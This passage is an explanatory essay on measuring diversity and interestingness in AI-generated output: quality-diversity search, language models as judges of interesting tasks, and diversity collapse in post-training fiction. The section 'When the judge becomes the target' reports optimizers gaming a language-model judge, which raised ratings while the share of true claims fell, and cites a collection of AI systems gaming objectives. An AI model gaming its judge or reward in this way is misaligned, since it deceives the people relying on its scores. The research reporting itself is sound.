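Static scores poorly on all three accounts, but their scores can differ for more ordinary sets. Ten thousand photographs of snow crystals show great variety arising from simple laws, so they score well by Leibniz's formula. They score worse by Yudkowsky's standard, because most viewers would have little left to learn after the first few dozen.

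### Learning similarity from comparisons

None of these accounts includes a procedure for scoring a picture. Engineers have instead tried to learn from people which items are alike, as Li and colleagues did with DARLING's semantic classifier.

Some of this work belongs to quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for many good solutions that differ from one another. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides a space of features into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. The total score is

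Σ (highest quality found in the cell), summed over all cells

A thousand near-copies in the same cell therefore count once. But somebody has to choose the features, such as the position of a robot arm's hand.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, introduced a method called QDHF that learns the features. An evaluator sees three items and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The method gives each item a short list of coordinates, z, and if the evaluator picks the second item, training reduces

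max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a margin. If m is 1 and the two distances are 2 and 2.5, the result is 0.5. Training then adjusts the coordinates until the third item is at least 1 farther from the first than the second is. Early solutions are often poor, and the differences between them may not matter later, so QDHF keeps collecting comparisons and updating the coordinates as the search improves.

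In two of the tests, a computer made the comparisons from the true positions of a robot arm or a robot in a maze, which let Ding and colleagues check what the method had learned. The table shows the percentage of true positions covered, both by everything the search found and by the collection it kept at the end. AURORA learns its features without any feedback.

| Method | Arm, all found | Arm, kept | Maze, all found | Maze, kept |
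|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions given | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| QDHF | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| QDHF without updates | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| AURORA (one version) | 63.2 | 18.9 | 46.7 | 22.8 |

QDHF searched almost as widely as a program that knew the true positions, but its final collection covered less, and only about half as much in the maze. The learned features evidently worked better for guiding the search than for selecting what to keep.

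For pictures, Ding and colleagues replaced live evaluators with DreamSim, a network trained on human judgments of similarity. QDHF raised the average distance between pictures for the same prompt from 0.405 to 0.517, but DreamSim also measured that distance, so part of the gain comes from scoring QDHF with the same network that guided it. In the user study, which is better evidence, 66.7% of judgments rated QDHF's pictures as more varied, against 24.8% for ordinary sampling that kept the pictures closest to the prompt. People also preferred QDHF's sets, by 58.4% to 31.9%.

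*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) tested a similar method on simulated control tasks and also found that the method's features matched human requirements much better than features learned from data alone.

Goodman thought that similar laboratory experiments, in which people compare colours or sounds, create a measure of similarity rather than reflect an existing one, and he saw no satisfactory way to check the results against everyday judgments. The question "Which of these is more like the first?" doesn't specify in what respect. The owner of a suitcase and the pilot could both answer honestly and disagree, and a single set of coordinates trained on both sets of answers would fit neither well.

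### Asking a language model what is interesting

Asking a language model takes fewer resources. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted to train agents that keep learning new tasks. A common method, similar to rewarding learning progress, chooses tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. But an agent can improve forever at trivial variants, such as arranging silverware in slightly different ways. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring, so OMNI uses one to pick out the interesting tasks.

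The main test used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that repeated the same thing several times, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. When GPT-3 classified a task as boring, OMNI multiplied its chance of selection by 0.001.

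If all 105 possible tasks showed equal progress, the boring ones would normally take up 86% of training. With perfect labels, OMNI would cut their share to 0.6%. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 also invented the tasks.

| Test | Random tasks | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
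|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI did almost as well in Crafter and BabyAI as a version with ideal labels. It also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". These results are strong evidence that OMNI can recognize obvious repeats, but weaker evidence that it can judge what is interesting, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. In the kitchen, the other two methods received random tasks that were mostly too hard, so much of OMNI's lead probably came from choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

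*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by having a language model write the code for whole new environments. A second check compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if the model rates it as uninteresting. In the one training run the paper describes in detail, the agent learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the check discarded only one.

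OMNI-EPIC's tasks had more varied embeddings than those from a version that did not request interesting tasks. OMNI-EPIC also had a higher count of tasks that were new, solved and interesting. But a language model also judged which tasks were interesting for that count, which gave an advantage to the system that had already consulted one.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate competition mathematics problems from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, its average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. One half of the human group explained 72% of the variation in the other half, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

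The models were much worse at matching the spread of opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far one set of ratings would have to shift, on average, to match another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The best model was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the other eleven were 15.6 to 21.9 points away. Small pools of different models came within about 9.1 points, which suggests that a pool represents people's tastes better than any single model.

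The reasoning models' ratings of interest and difficulty were also nearly interchangeable, with each explaining at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with an average of 47% for people. An optimizer rewarded by one of these models could probably raise its score just by making problems harder. The study used only 18 problems, and its models were from 2025, so newer models may be better judges.

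### When the judge becomes the target

Zhang and colleagues wrote that, by Goodhart's law, optimizing against any model of interestingness will reveal its flaws, and they suggested updating the model with new human judgments. OMNI puts little optimization pressure on this model because the agent is rewarded for completing tasks, not for making them sound interesting.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested the effect of stronger optimization. They had language models propose claims about how changes to small neural networks interact, and could check every claim exactly against two complete tables of existing results. An optimizer rewrote the models' instructions and workflow to raise another model's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models tested and on both tables, but the share of true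 claims fell by 46 to 68%. The result comes from a single optimizer run, so the size of the drop could differ in another.

An optimizer rewarded for claims that were both true and unexpected produced a different workflow, in which the model drafted 30 claims and then kept 10 that it judged true but predicted other models would judge doubtful. Yang and Shi scored each claim as 1 if true and 0 if false, minus the probability of its being true, which they estimated from a panel of other models. If that probability is 30%, a true claim scores 0.7 and a false one scores -0.3. For one model on one table, the new workflow raised the total score by 1.77 per run and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. The gain in score was no longer statistically significant when they based the probabilities on that model instead of the panel and allowed for the same claims recurring across runs.

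Fact-checking helps ensure that a claim is true, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is worth knowing. A surprising fact about small neural networks, for example, may interest hardly anyone.

Better instructions for the judge may not be enough either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of revising a judge's instructions. Four rounds of changes to the criteria brought no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The paper recommends basing the final decision on mechanical checks, which persuasion can't affect. That works for software, which can pass or fail a test, but no such test exists for whether a story is interesting.

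Using the judge as a gate seems safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system searched for training methods that would make models less prone to flattery or to seeking power. In one version, it could train a model with a method only if a judge rated the idea's surprise above 60. The judge rated the winning methods as more novel than those from the search without the gate. They also scored better on flattery and equally well on power seeking.

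A surprise rating of 90 helps an idea no more than a rating of 61, which limits the pressure on the judge. However, the system could resubmit rejected ideas without limit, and enough attempts could find a dull idea that the judge overrates. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour and concludes that large pretrained models haven't ended the gaming of objectives and can make it worse. Two of OMNI's designers worked on the paper.

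### Stories with the same emotional arc

A variety measure can miss a lot in fiction, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Training a language model to follow instructions and please its users often makes its stories more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, after such training, stories for the same prompt converged when measured with embeddings but still counted as distinct when tested for logical contradictions. Both results can be right because two stories can contradict each other on every event and still have similar themes.

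*Narrative Flattening* (2026) objects that measures based on words or embeddings don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. It proposes looking at theme, emotion and style directly.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied this kind of test to models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. It looked at two features a reader might notice: a story's emotional arc (how its mood rises and falls) and its type of opening. The stories still converged in both. The study's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplified slight, unstated preferences for certain patterns in the training data.

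A developer could also reward variety in emotional arc and type of opening, much as DivLM does for genre, style, tone and names. This would push the model to vary both, but it could keep repeating any feature the developer hadn't thought to include.
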